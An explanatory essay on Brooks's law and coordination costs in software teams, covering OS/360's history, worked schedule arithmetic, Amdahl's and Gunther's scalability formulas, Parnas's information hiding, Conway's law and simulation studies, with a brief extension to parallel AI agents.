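# Brooks's Law and the Limits of Speeding Up Work by Adding People or AI Agents

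## What did Brooks argue about adding people to a project?

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It comes from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on managing large programming projects. Brooks reasoned that new workers have to learn the project before they are of much use, and someone already on it has to teach them. They then have to coordinate with everyone else, and adding people doesn't speed up some of the work. Doubling a team therefore seldom halves the time a job takes, and if the project is already behind schedule, Brooks argued, the extra people can delay it further.

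Brooks was an engineer and manager at IBM before he became a professor at the University of North Carolina. In the early 1960s IBM decided to build System/360, a family of large and small computers that would all run the same programs. Brooks led the hardware side. The main piece of software was OS/360, an operating system, which runs a computer's other programs and allocates its memory and devices. According to History of Computer Communications, the task force behind the plan estimated that programming would cost $125 million, at a time when IBM was spending $10 million a year on programming.

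In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Fred Brooks* (2007), Brooks recalls that the software was "in an utter mess" by February 1964, two months before IBM announced the machines, and that he moved across to see what he could save. According to another Computer History Museum account, IBM had to write three separate operating systems for the smallest machines. OS/360 came out in April or May 1965, ran slowly, and did not reach a respectable state until November. In his preface, Brooks admits that it was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries. He estimated that the whole effort from 1963 through 1966 probably took 5,000 man-years.

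In the essay that states the law, Brooks argues from the nature of the work and from an invented project. He does not record how the OS/360 schedule changed as staff joined. Later retellings turn OS/360 into a neat story. In The Japan Times' *Why big IT projects go wrong* (2013), IBM keeps adding programmers to OS/360, the problems get worse, and Brooks has his epiphany.

### Why the man-month misleads

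A man-month is the work one person does in one month. Managers used it to size jobs, so a job of 12 man-months might go to three people for four months or to four people for three. Cost does rise with the number of people times the number of months, but Brooks argues in the title essay of *The Mythical Man-Month* that progress does not. Using the unit can lead managers to treat people and months as interchangeable, which they are only when workers can divide a task and do their parts without communicating.

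Reaping wheat and picking cotton are perfectly partitionable tasks. Each worker can take a strip of field and work without talking to the others, so 12 man-months of picking takes one person a year or twelve people a month.

Some work can't be divided because each step depends on the one before. Brooks's example is childbirth, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Adding workers to such tasks has no effect on the schedule.

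Other tasks can be divided only if the workers keep communicating. Adding workers still shortens these tasks, but less than proportionally, because communicating is also work. The coordination cost is the time and effort workers spend informing one another, waiting for one another and reconciling their work.

In the worst case, every part of the task affects every other part. Adding workers then shortens the job at first, but past some point the extra coordination takes more time than dividing the work saves, and each new worker lengthens the job. Brooks placed software in this category, calling it "an exercise in complex interrelationships". He offers no measurements, though, so his argument makes it plausible that a turning point exists but doesn't establish whether it comes at five people or five hundred.

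### What a new worker costs

Brooks (1995), in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, lists three ways adding people increases the total effort: training newcomers, extra communication, and the work and disruption of dividing the job again.

Training is part of what managers now call ramp-up, the period in which a new worker learns the project and takes up experienced workers' time. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Each has to do this learning individually, so the total amount of learning rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. In a Fortune magazine interview, *Quoted Often, Followed Rarely* (Roth, 2005), Brooks added that only experienced workers can teach the newcomers, so they stop their own work to do it. The newcomers produce nothing at first, then less than the others, and for a while they also introduce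 errors into the product.

This limits how fast a project can grow even when it is on time. In his notes, Brooks cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain a build-up of about 30 percent a year, and that faster growth strains the informal contacts people use to find things out. F. J. Corbató of MIT told Brooks to expect a yearly turnover of 20 percent on a long project. Much of a project's capacity to absorb new people may therefore be used to replace those who leave.

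Brooks considered communication the worse burden because it can grow with the number of pairs of workers, n(n−1)/2, which increases faster than the number of workers.

Adding people means dividing the work again, which is easy to overlook. A program split into three parts does not divide naturally into five. Someone has to reassign the work and move the boundaries between parts, so the team has to discard some of what it has finished.

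Each round of hiring requires training the new workers and re-dividing the work once, but the added communication continues until the project ends. A worker who joins near the deadline has only weeks, rather than the months an early hire would have, to make up for the time spent on training and re-dividing. By then there may also be little work left that a newcomer could usefully take on.

### Why testing resists extra hands

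The work left near the deadline is mostly testing and debugging. Brooks held that the need to do steps in order affects this work more thoroughly than any other part of the schedule. The next fault often appears only after a programmer has fixed the last one and run the program again. People can test separate components at the same time, but they cannot test the whole system until every component is ready. Testing the whole system also reveals new kinds of faults, because parts that work alone can interact in unexpected ways, and the number of combinations to try grows very quickly with the number of parts. The last difficult faults take the longest to find. Charles Portman of the British firm International Computers Limited told Brooks that when everything works and is all integrated, four months of work remain.

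As a rule of thumb, Brooks gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the complete system. Few of the projects he examined had scheduled half their time for testing, but most spent half on it. Many were on schedule until system testing.

These fractions explain much of the law. If a manager hired so many programmers that coding took no time, a twelve-month project would be only two months shorter. The other ten months go to planning and testing, where extra programmers help much less.

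### The late project, worked through

Brooks imagines a project estimated at 12 man-months. The manager assigns three people to it for four months, with a milestone due at the end of each month, but the team takes two months to reach the first one.

If only the first quarter of the job was harder than expected, the rest still needs 9 man-months of work. Finishing it in the two months left would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two.

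One of the three experienced people spends the third month training the two newcomers, which uses 3 man-months that were not in the original estimate. The other two continue the original work, so 7 man-months of it remain at the end of the month. Five trained people can supply only 5 in the month that is left. The team has also had to re-divide a three-part job into five and will need a longer system test, so the work remaining is well over 7 man-months. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

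Brooks's figures are consistent, but his conclusion depends on extra work that he doesn't quantify. Three people left alone need three more months for their 9 man-months, and they finish at the end of month five. If training were the only extra work, the enlarged team would finish at month 4.4, more than two weeks sooner. For it to finish at the end of month five, 10 man-months of work must remain after training rather than 7, so re-dividing the work and extra testing have to add 3 man-months. That is a third of the work left when the manager hired. The figure is plausible for tightly connected software, but it is an assumption.

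| Decision at the end of month two | Work left at the end of month three | People from then on | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 6 man-months | 3 | Month 5 |
| Add two, counting training only | 7 man-months | 5 | Month 4.4 |
| Add two, with 3 man-months for re-dividing and testing | 10 man-months | 5 | Month 5 |
| Add four, counting training only | 7 man-months | 7 | Month 4 |

The last row is Brooks's own calculation of what it would take to meet the deadline. He points out that the other overhead would require still more people, and that a team of seven or more needs to be organized differently from a team of three.

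In this example, the project finishes at the same time as it would have without the new people. It finishes later if the unquantified extra effort exceeds 3 man-months, or if the manager panics. At the end of month three, the team still hasn't reached the second milestone, and the manager is tempted to hire again, which would require another round of training. Brooks compares this habit to putting out a fire with gasoline.

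Brooks also mentions a more pessimistic reading of the first delay, in which the whole job takes twice the estimate. Then 18 man-months remain and the manager wants six more people. Brooks leaves this calculation to the reader, but assures them that the result will be worse and later than if the original three had continued under a new schedule. The arithmetic does not obviously support this, and the claim is too strong unless he had further rounds of hiring in mind. Three people would finish at month eight. Nine people, after a month in which one veteran trains six newcomers, would finish before month five if no time were lost except to training. To finish later than month eight, they would have to lose more than 29 man-months to re-dividing the work and testing, which is more than the 24 man-months the whole job requires.

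### How far the law reaches

Brooks introduced the law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and in 1995, after considering later studies, he kept it as a rule of thumb. It concerns projects that are already late. As he told Roth, by the time a manager knows that a project is late, it must be at least in the middle, with the work divided and under way. The law does not apply to starting with a large team or adding people early.

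Brooks thought it was better to cut the task down or to set a new date with enough slack that the team would not have to move it again. In the interview he added a third option, shipping the essentials first and leaving the rest for a second version.

The law is also narrower than the claim that large teams are inefficient, which Brooks believed too. It concerns when a project finishes, not how much each person gets done. A team of 200 that wastes half its effort still finishes sooner than a team of 10 that wastes none. Brooks used OS/360 as an example. He imagined it being built by ten outstanding people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and assumed that the lighter communication in so small a team made them seven times as productive again. They would still have needed ten years for the 5,000 man-years of work, and by then the product might have been obsolete. He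 concluded that a really big system needs a big team.

Brooks ends his title essay with a claim broader than the law, since it applies from the first day of any project, not only to late ones. A project's serial constraints determine how many months it needs, and the number of independent subtasks determines the most people it can use. A manager can plan for fewer people and more months, but cannot get a workable schedule from more people and fewer months. The claim is therefore an objection to any plan to finish sooner by hiring a large number of people.

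### Conceptual integrity

Brooks had another reason for wanting few people in charge of a design, which concerned quality more than speed. He thought the most important consideration in system design was conceptual integrity, his term for a design that follows one consistent set of ideas. He thought it better to leave out good features than to include many that do not fit together. Each user has to make sense of the whole product, so the design should come from one mind, or from a very few that agree. Free and instant communication would not remove this difficulty, because a hundred designers could know all about one another's ideas and still each have different ones.

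Brooks's remedy was to separate architecture, the full description of what the user sees, from implementation, the machinery that makes it work. In a clock, the architecture is the face, hands and winding knob, and the implementation is the mechanism inside the case. A few people decide the architecture, and many others can then work on the implementation. Within each implementing group, Brooks favoured a "surgical team", in which one programmer does the critical work and the others support that person.

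He learned this on OS/360. The manager of architecture wanted ten months for his 10 good people to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program promised that his 150 people would do it on time, and pointed out that they would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, the specifications were poor, and Brooks estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to the debugging. In the Computer History Museum interview he still called it his worst decision on the project. Nobody can know how the ten would have done, and the extra year is Brooks's own estimate, but the temptation to start people on a job because they are available is easy to recognize. In *Mythical Man Month*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) names conceptual integrity, rather than the law, as perhaps the most enduring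 lesson he took from Brooks's book.

Brooks's argument now also applies to AI agents. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor or web browser, and takes many steps toward a goal. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent's work and cost are often measured in tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, so it has to hold everything an agent needs to know at a given moment about the project and the other agents. Anyone with enough computing hardware can start thousands of identical copies in minutes, and the prospect of millions makes it tempting again to treat workers and months as interchangeable. If they were, and each agent worked at a person's pace, a million agents would complete the 5,000 man-years of work on OS/360 in under two days. But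 two agents that change the same program still have to reconcile their changes, and the complete system still can't be tested until it has been built.

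## How fast do coordination costs grow, and how far can organization cut them?

Brooks's formula for the number of pairs in a group of n workers is n(n−1)/2. Each worker has n − 1 colleagues, and the formula divides by two because n(n−1) counts every pair twice. Five workers form 10 pairs, 10 workers form 45, 25 form 300 and 50 form 1,225. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

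The number of pairs counts the channels people could use, not the messages they send. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks says only that there "may be communication" across them. The effort grows in step with the number of pairs if every part of the job has to be coordinated separately with every other part, but two people whose tasks don't affect each other have no reason to use their channel. The count can also be too low, because some questions need three or four people to discuss them together. Ten workers form 45 pairs but 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and 25 workers form more than 33 million such groups. No project holds a meeting for every possible group, so how much people talk must depend on how they divide the work.

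Estimating how much output a team loses to communication requires an assumption about how much time each channel takes. The Shape of Code blog post *Maximum team size before progress begins to stall* (2018) describes an analysis by Robert Tausworthe in which people split their time between communicating and writing code. In a simple version, everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour with each colleague. In a team of five, each person loses two hours. In a team of 41, each person loses 20 hours, and the team gets as much done as 20.5 people who didn't need to communicate. No larger team gets more done at this rate. A team of 61 does the work of about 15 such people, and in a team of 81 nobody has any time left to write code.

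### Amdahl's law

Even if communication took no time, a team would still be limited by serial steps, such as Brooks's system test, which cannot begin until earlier work is finished, however many workers there are. Computer designers faced the same limit in the 1960s, when some wanted to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against this approach in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a specialized machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The machine would therefore be at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

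Amdahl gave no equation, but others later turned his argument into one, now known as Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of the job that is serial when one worker does all of it. That share takes as long as before, and n workers divide the rest, so the time falls from 1 to s + (1−s)/n. The speedup is then

n / (1 + s(n−1)).

As the number of workers n grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, where s is the fraction of the job that is serial. If 5 percent of a job is serial, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one worker.

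In Brooks's twelve-month project, where extra programmers could shorten only the coding, s is 5/6 and the limit is just 1.2.

Close to the limit, extra workers add almost no speed, and only doing the serial part faster helps much. Amdahl drew this conclusion about computers, writing that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

Amdahl's argument assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that the job can grow with the number of processors. If the serial part stays the same while the rest grows, the speedup is s + (1−s)n, which increases without limit as processors are added. Neil Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, accepts the formula but adds that such speedups have been hard to achieve in practice. For software teams, Gustafson's point suggests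 that a large staff may be able to build a bigger system in the same time, even if it can't build the same system much sooner. That usually doesn't help a late project, because its manager wants the system already promised.

### The universal scalability law

Under Amdahl's law an extra worker never slows a job down. Gunther, who studies computer performance, added a term that allows for this. His universal scalability law gives the output of n workers, compared with the output of one, as

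n / (1 + s(n−1) + k·n(n−1)).

The n on top is what the group would produce if workers and time were interchangeable. The two terms below it reduce that output:

- s(n−1) stands for contention, the time workers spend waiting for something that only one of them can use at once. It covers serial steps and queues.
- k·n(n−1) stands for what Gunther calls coherency, the cost of keeping everyone's information consistent. When one processor changes some data, the copies that the others hold are out of date until they exchange the new version. This cost grows with the number of pairs. The expression n(n−1) is twice the number of pairs, and Gunther lets k absorb the factor of two.

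Gunther compares the coherency term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. The sizes of the contention and coherency terms depend on the task. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) classes a parallel text search as having neither, because each processor can search its own part of the text. Tasks that have to lock a shared resource have contention. An online reservation system has both, since many customers change the same record of free seats. A team writing one program is closer to the reservation system than to the text search.

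With s = 0.05 and k = 0.001, a job that would take one worker 1,000 days has 50 days of serial work and 950 days of work that can be shared. Each worker after the first adds one day to the schedule for keeping the group consistent, so n workers take 50 + 950/n + (n−1) days. The thirty-first worker shortens the shared part by slightly more than the day they add, and the thirty-second by slightly less. The fastest team therefore has 31 people, who finish in about 111 days, nine times as fast as one person. In general, speed peaks at √((1−s)/k) workers.

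| Workers | Days, k = 0.001 | Speedup | Days, k = 0 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 244 | 4.1 | 240 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 154 | 6.5 | 145 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 117 | 8.6 | 98 | 10.3 |
| 31 | 111 | 9.0 | 81 | 12.4 |
| 50 | 118 | 8.5 | 69 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 159 | 6.3 | 60 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 0.95 | 51 | 19.6 |

When k is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law: more workers always help a little, and the speedup approaches 20. When k is above zero, however small, the speedup peaks and adding more workers then slows the group down, to the point that in this example a thousand workers take longer than one.

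The curve is nearly flat around the peak. Going from 20 workers to 31 saves six days, so a manager who has to pay them would stop well short of 31. The peak's position depends mostly on k, but changes only with its square root. If coordination took a tenth as much effort, the best team would grow from 31 people to about 97, and the job would take 69 days instead of 111.

Gunther derives the formula from an older model, in which machines break down and queue for a single repairman. A lead programmer who answers everyone's questions is much like the repairman. Suppose each programmer works for 19 hours and then needs an hour with the lead. Then s = 0.05, and 20 programmers would take up all the lead's time, which is why the limit is 20. Now suppose each answer takes 2 percent longer for every other person in the queue, perhaps because the lead has more open questions to keep track of. Then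 k = 0.001, with the same peak at 31. The formula describes the worst case, in which everybody goes to the lead at once. A team that spreads its questions over the week would do better than the table shows.

The values of s and k in this example are invented. Engineers estimate them for a real computer by fitting the curve to its measured performance, and Gunther reports that falling output is common where processors share data that any of them can change. He used "universal" to mean that the formula applies to any computer architecture. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) extends it to groups of robots, but only measurements of real projects could show whether the curve fits human teams and where it turns down.

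The formula also has no term for ramp-up. It describes a team that has already settled in, so a manager can't use it to predict what will happen in the month after hiring ten people. It also leaves out duplication, where several workers produce the same result and the extra copies are worth nothing.

### What a hierarchy saves

Large organizations limit who talks to whom. *How Do Committees Invent?* (Melvin Conway, 1968) describes the usual military-style arrangement, in which each person has at most one superior and about seven subordinates. Everyone except the person at the top has one channel upwards, so a hierarchy of 25 people has 24 channels, whatever its shape, compared with 300 if everyone talked to everyone. A looser arrangement has five teams of five, in which all the members of a team talk to one another and the five leaders also talk among themselves. This gives 10 channels in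 each team and 10 between the leaders, or 60 in all.

| Arrangement of 25 people | Channels | Most channels held by one person | Most go-betweens on a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 300 | 24 | 0 |
| One manager with 24 subordinates | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| A head, four deputies, five people under each | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| Five teams of five, leaders all connected | 60 | 8 | 2 |

Each arrangement has drawbacks. At half an hour a week per channel, everyone in the first group spends 12 hours a week talking. With a single manager, only the manager spends that long, but every question between two workers has to wait for the manager. Deputies reduce the manager's load, but a message between people in different branches now goes through three others, each of whom may be busy and may leave something out. If each passes on nine tenths of what matters, about 73 percent arrives. Teams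 with connected leaders have shorter chains, and members of the same team can settle most things directly. However, the leaders have twice as many channels as their members and must know enough about their own team's work to speak for it.

As an organization grows, a hierarchy saves more communication channels, but messages may have to pass through more people. A thousand workers have 499,500 possible channels, and a hierarchy needs only 999. If each manager has up to seven subordinates, the hierarchy needs five levels, and a message from one branch to another may pass through seven people. If each of them passed on nine tenths of what they received, less than half of the message would arrive.

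A hierarchy cuts the number of channels, but it saves effort only if most people have little to say to those in other branches. If two people in different branches need to agree on something, sending the message through three go-betweens takes four conversations instead of one. Brooks held that the purpose of organization is to reduce the amount of communication needed, and that division of labour and specialization achieve this. A tree suits authority, because nobody can serve two masters, but he thought it a "barely passable approximation" to the way people on a project need to talk. Companies set up committees and task forces to make up for its gaps. His remedies, and those of Parnas and Conway, aim to leave people with less to discuss.

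### The surgical team

One way to cut coordination costs is to let fewer people make the decisions. Brooks's surgical team, based on a proposal by Harlan Mills, has ten members, but one of them, the surgeon, specifies, designs, codes, tests and documents the program. The copilot knows all the code, argues with the surgeon about the design and could take over in an emergency.

The other eight do work the surgeon would otherwise have to do. An administrator manages money, staff and machines, and an editor turns the surgeon's drafts into finished documentation. Each of these two has a secretary. A program clerk files every version of the program and the results of every run, where the whole team can see them. A toolsmith builds and maintains the team's software tools, a tester prepares the tests, and a "language lawyer" knows the programming language's obscure features.

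The surgeon and the copilot don't split the program between them as two ordinary partners would, so they don't have to negotiate over what the halves share, such as memory. When they disagree, the surgeon decides. The specialists deal mostly with the surgeon and have little to settle with one another. Lecture slides from the University of Colorado give a maximum of 13 communication channels for this arrangement, compared with 45 for ten people who all talk to one another.

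Brooks hoped to build large systems this way. Two hundred people could form 20 surgical teams, and only the 20 surgeons would have to agree. The slides compare the 19,900 pairs among 200 people with the 190 pairs among 20 surgeons. This slightly overstates the reduction because it leaves out the channels inside the teams. With 13 channels in each team, the total is 450, which is still a reduction of nearly 98 percent. Brooks added that the surgeons would need a system architect above them to keep the whole design consistent.

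The team can't design or write code faster than its surgeon, and most of its members write none of the program. This arrangement makes sense only if good programmers are far better than ordinary ones. Brooks cites a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. He also wanted the surgeon to have great talent and ten years of experience, so a manager with 20 teams would have to find 20 such people. In 1975 Brooks could point to only one small test of the arrangement, which he said had gone phenomenally well. Some of the roles have also become dated, and the Colorado slides call the program clerk "probably obsolete".

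### Information hiding

On OS/360, Brooks tried to keep every programmer informed about everything. Each had a copy of the project workbook, which contained the objectives, specifications, technical standards and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick. The daily changes averaged 150 pages, and filing them by hand began to take up a significant part of each programmer's day. The project then switched to microfiche, which saved a million dollars and made the filing much easier, but the programmers still had just as much to read.

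Gunther's k represents this kind of cost. When the number of programmers doubles, they make roughly twice as many changes, and twice as many people have to read each one, so total reading roughly quadruples.

David Parnas of Carnegie-Mellon University took the opposite view, that programmers work best when they do not see the inside of one another's parts. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) shows how to divide a program so that they don't need to. Parnas defines a module as a part of the system that one person or group is responsible for. Its interface is what people working on other modules may know and rely on. His method, information hiding, is to list the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and assign each to a single module whose interface does not reveal it.

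His example is a small program that makes an index. For each line of text, it produces every version that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Good cooking takes time" also becomes "cooking takes time Good", "takes time Good cooking" and "time Good cooking takes". The program then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a line by any of its words.

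Parnas says most programmers would divide this program by its steps. One module reads the lines, another makes the shifted versions, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them. Each module works on data that an earlier one left in memory, so all four programmers have to know exactly how the data is arranged there. In the alternative, one module stores the lines, and only its programmer knows how they are stored. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line seven.

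Parnas then lists decisions that a later programmer might want to change. One is to keep all the lines in the computer's main memory, which may be impossible for a large job. Another is to pack four characters into each unit of memory. Changing either decision means changing every module in the version divided by steps, but only one in the version that uses information hiding. The decision to index the shifted lines rather than store copies of them affects three modules in the step-based version and one in the information-hiding version. A change to the input format affects only one module in either version.

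The two divisions also differ in what the programmers have to agree on before they can work separately. When they divide by steps, they have to design the shared tables together, which is a major part of the job because the tables are complicated and the program's speed depends on them. They need to agree on much less if they hide the decisions, little more than the names of some functions and what information each takes. Parnas concludes that independent work can begin much earlier this way.

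The example shows why some divisions need less coordination than others, but it doesn't measure how much time a team would save. Parnas says a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and he tested the second division only in student projects. He also admits that, without special tools, a program divided this way may run more slowly because its modules call one another so often.

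Brooks rejected the idea in 1975 because it requires every interface to be complete and precise, and he thought depending on this was a "recipe for disaster". He describes a programmer who makes one function slower because statistics show it will rarely be needed, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on the function being fast. The function's name and inputs have not changed, so a programmer who can see only those has no warning.

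Twenty years later, Brooks (1995) changed his mind, writing in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He now called information hiding the only way to raise the level of software design. He still warned that either method can end in disaster, and that programmers who can't see behind an interface may misunderstand what it does, which leads to faults. But Parnas's method persuaded him because it handles change better.

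### Keeping an interface stable

Hiding a decision removes the need to tell others when it changes. A change to the interface still affects everyone who uses it, so hiding decisions saves communication only while the interface stays the same. People are tempted to change it, however. Brooks observes that when a new machine doesn't match its manual, people usually change the manual, because that is quicker and cheaper than changing the machine.

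The hardware side of System/360 avoided this because several groups were building different models from one specification. Changing the specification would have meant changing the machines that already followed it, so it was often cheaper to correct the machine that didn't. For the same reason, Brooks recommended that anyone defining a new programming language have at least two groups implement it from the start. The extra implementation adds real expense, but it helps keep the groups to the language's definition.

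Even a stable specification leaves questions open. Brooks wanted programmers to telephone the architect instead of guessing, and the architect to log each question and answer. Every week the architects would combine their logs and send them to everybody. The whole project would still receive some communication, but it would be a list of answers rather than 150 pages a day about the internals of other people's programs.

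### Conway's law

Parnas assumed that programmers can choose the best division and then assign people to it. Conway noticed that the organization often comes first and shapes the design. He claimed that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, which Brooks later named Conway's law. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved the thesis. *Datamation*, a computing magazine, published it in April 1968.

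If two parts of a system work together, their designers must at some point have agreed how, which isn't necessary for parts with no connection. A diagram of the system's parts and connections will therefore look like a diagram of the groups that designed it and the contacts between them, with some parts merged where one group designed several.

In one of Conway's examples, a research organization had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

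The story proves little, and Conway concedes in a footnote that his claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. According to Softpanorama, Harvard Business School researchers later found that distributed teams tend to develop more modular products. This fits Conway's law, but it could also mean that modular products are the ones distributed teams manage to develop.

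If Conway's law is even roughly right, a manager who divides people into teams has already made some of the design decisions. Two groups that never talk can't design parts that work closely together, so the organization can no longer pursue any design that needs such parts. In Conway's words, no design group is "both organized and unbiased". The law also implies that adding people changes what they build, as well as how long it takes. Two people working for a year cost about the same as a hundred working for a week, but they can't work in the same structure, so they will not produce similar systems. Conway believed that the two people, if well chosen, would produce the better system.

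He advised organizing a project according to who needs to talk to whom. In a modular system, this means putting people whose work is closely connected on the same team and setting team boundaries where the interfaces are simplest.

### Dividing the work before the design is known

Somebody has to define the modules and their interfaces before others can build them separately. Parnas likewise says that decisions affecting more than one module have to come before independent work begins. Modular design therefore adds serial work at the start to reduce coordination later, and whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the team.

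Suppose that careful design would cut k to a tenth of its value in the 1,000-day job. The best team is then about 97 people, who need 69 days plus the design time. Without the extra design, 31 people finish in 111 days. The extra design shortens the project if it takes less than 41 days, but the project then needs three times as many people. For a team of ten, the lower k saves only eight days, so even two weeks of extra design would delay the finish. A small team can reasonably start with a rough division of the work and talk as it goes.

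While architects design a system, programmers can begin to choose algorithms, plan the structure of their own parts and build tools, as long as they have a rough idea of what the system will do and clear limits on its speed and size. Brooks argued this in reply to managers who feared that their staff would sit idle during the design phase. He believed from experience that a system with a unified design is faster to build and test, so the early delay doesn't lengthen the project overall. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for it. The overlap is also limited, because programmers have to guess at parts of any work that depends on a decision the architects haven't made.

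Modularity fails when the designers choose the wrong division, and they often can't know in advance which one is right. Parnas made such a mistake in his own small example. His interface for the module that shifts the lines specified their output order, which no other module needed to know. This ruled out programs that produced the lines already sorted. He called it a design error and saw it only in hindsight. On a large project, many people may have built on the interface before anyone notices such a mistake. They then have to negotiate a new interface and redo their work, which brings back the coordination that the design was supposed to remove.

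Conway thought the first design is almost never the best one possible, and he wanted organizations to stay small and flexible so that they could still change it. He said they seldom do because a manager who misses a deadline without having used all the available staff can expect to be blamed. This puts pressure on a designer who would rather keep working on the problem to divide it and hand out the pieces before anyone understands it well enough to know where to divide it. At that stage there may be no good way to divide it. Programmers looking for the cause of an unexplained fault, or testing whether a new approach will work, don't yet have modules to assign. Extra people can try different ideas at the same time, but they either have to keep telling one another what they have found or risk finding the same thing twice.

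## Do studies of human teams bear Brooks's law out?

A direct test of Brooks's law would require two copies of the same late project, with people added to only one. Real projects happen once, so the evidence comes from simulations, records of finished projects, open-source software and experiments on groups. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Brooks's. Adding people late makes a project more expensive, but whether it also delays the finish depends largely on how much time is left. The studies contradict one another on the wider question of whether people in large teams get less done.

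### Simulating a late project

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick came closest to the ideal test by simulating it. Their book *Software Project Dynamics* (1991) uses a computer model that can repeat the same software project with different hiring decisions. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) describes how the model works. It draws on a field study of project managers in five organizations, contains more than 100 causal links and allows for the time new staff take to become productive. The simulated manager divides the remaining man-days of work by the days left to find how many people the project needs. With 300 man-days of work and 30 days left, the project needs ten people. The manager then hires towards that number, but takes on only as many newcomers as the veterans can handle.

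The simulated manager also has poor information. Early in a project, managers can't easily see how much of a program is finished, so they tend to judge progress by how much of the budget they have spent. Their reports then match the plan until the money has nearly run out, which helps explain why managers often hire late.

Abdel-Hamid checked the model against DE-A, a NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA expected the program to have 16,000 instructions and take 1,100 man-days over 320 working days. It ended up with 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 man-days over 380 days. NASA wanted the software finished 90 days before launch, so managers hired heavily near the end. The model reproduced the project's staffing, cost and schedule well. We can't tell from the project's figures whether the late hiring helped, because the program also grew by half. DE-A was also small,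 averaging about six people, so the close match is only weak evidence that the model would work for a project the size of OS/360.

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick tested Brooks's law by varying how many people joined a medium-sized project and when. Brooks reports that they concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more costly but does not always make it finish later. Newcomers slow the work at first, and the project needs weeks to recover, so adding them early is much safer.

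Brooks's own example of a 12-man-month project shows why adding people can raise a project's cost without delaying it. Each newcomer uses half a month of a veteran's time and produces nothing for a month. The newcomer then needs another half month of full work to make up for the veteran's lost work. If training is the only thing that slows the work, someone who joins less than six weeks before the end delays the project, and someone who joins earlier speeds it up. Either way, the project pays for an extra month and a half of work.

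A simpler model by Richard Stutzke gave a similar result. Stutzke tested it on a real project that slipped midway, doubled its staff and still met its original date. That project is a counterexample to the law as Brooks worded it, though one success can't show how often adding staff to a late project works. Stutzke left the extra communication out of his model because he considered it a minor effect. He also advised managers to choose late recruits who would work within the existing process and not try to improve it.

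Brooks replied that neither model includes the work of re-dividing the job, which he had often found difficult. This is a serious omission, since the conclusion of his own example depends partly on that work. He also thought it unclear whether Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had allowed for communication, but Abdel-Hamid's 1990 paper lists communication and coordination among the model's losses. Brooks still stood by the law, but he didn't measure the work of re-dividing either, so we don't know how often the exceptions occur.

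A simulation's results also depend on the values its builders choose. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* reports another experiment with the model, which found that the rates at which people leave, join and learn the job can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. A manager who doesn't know how quickly newcomers will learn therefore can't use the model to tell whether hiring will help.

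### How far extra staff can shorten a schedule

Barry Boehm collected data on 63 software projects, most of them in aerospace and about 25 of them at the engineering company TRW. According to Brooks, Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, is about

2.5 × (effort in man-months)^(1/3).

A project that needs eight times as much work should therefore take twice as long, with four times as many people on average. Cost rises slowly if the schedule is longer than the calculated time and steeply if it is shorter. Hardly any projects finished in less than three-quarters of that time, however many people worked on them.

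| Effort, man-months | Cheapest schedule, months | Average team | Three-quarters of the schedule, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| 512 | 20 | 25.6 | 15 |
| 4,096 | 40 | 102 | 30 |

The formula can't hold for projects of every size. Brooks estimated that OS/360 took 5,000 man-years, or 60,000 man-months. For that much work, the formula gives a cheapest schedule of 98 months and a practical minimum of about 73, but IBM did it in roughly four years. Either the pattern doesn't hold for very large projects or OS/360 was really many projects running side by side.

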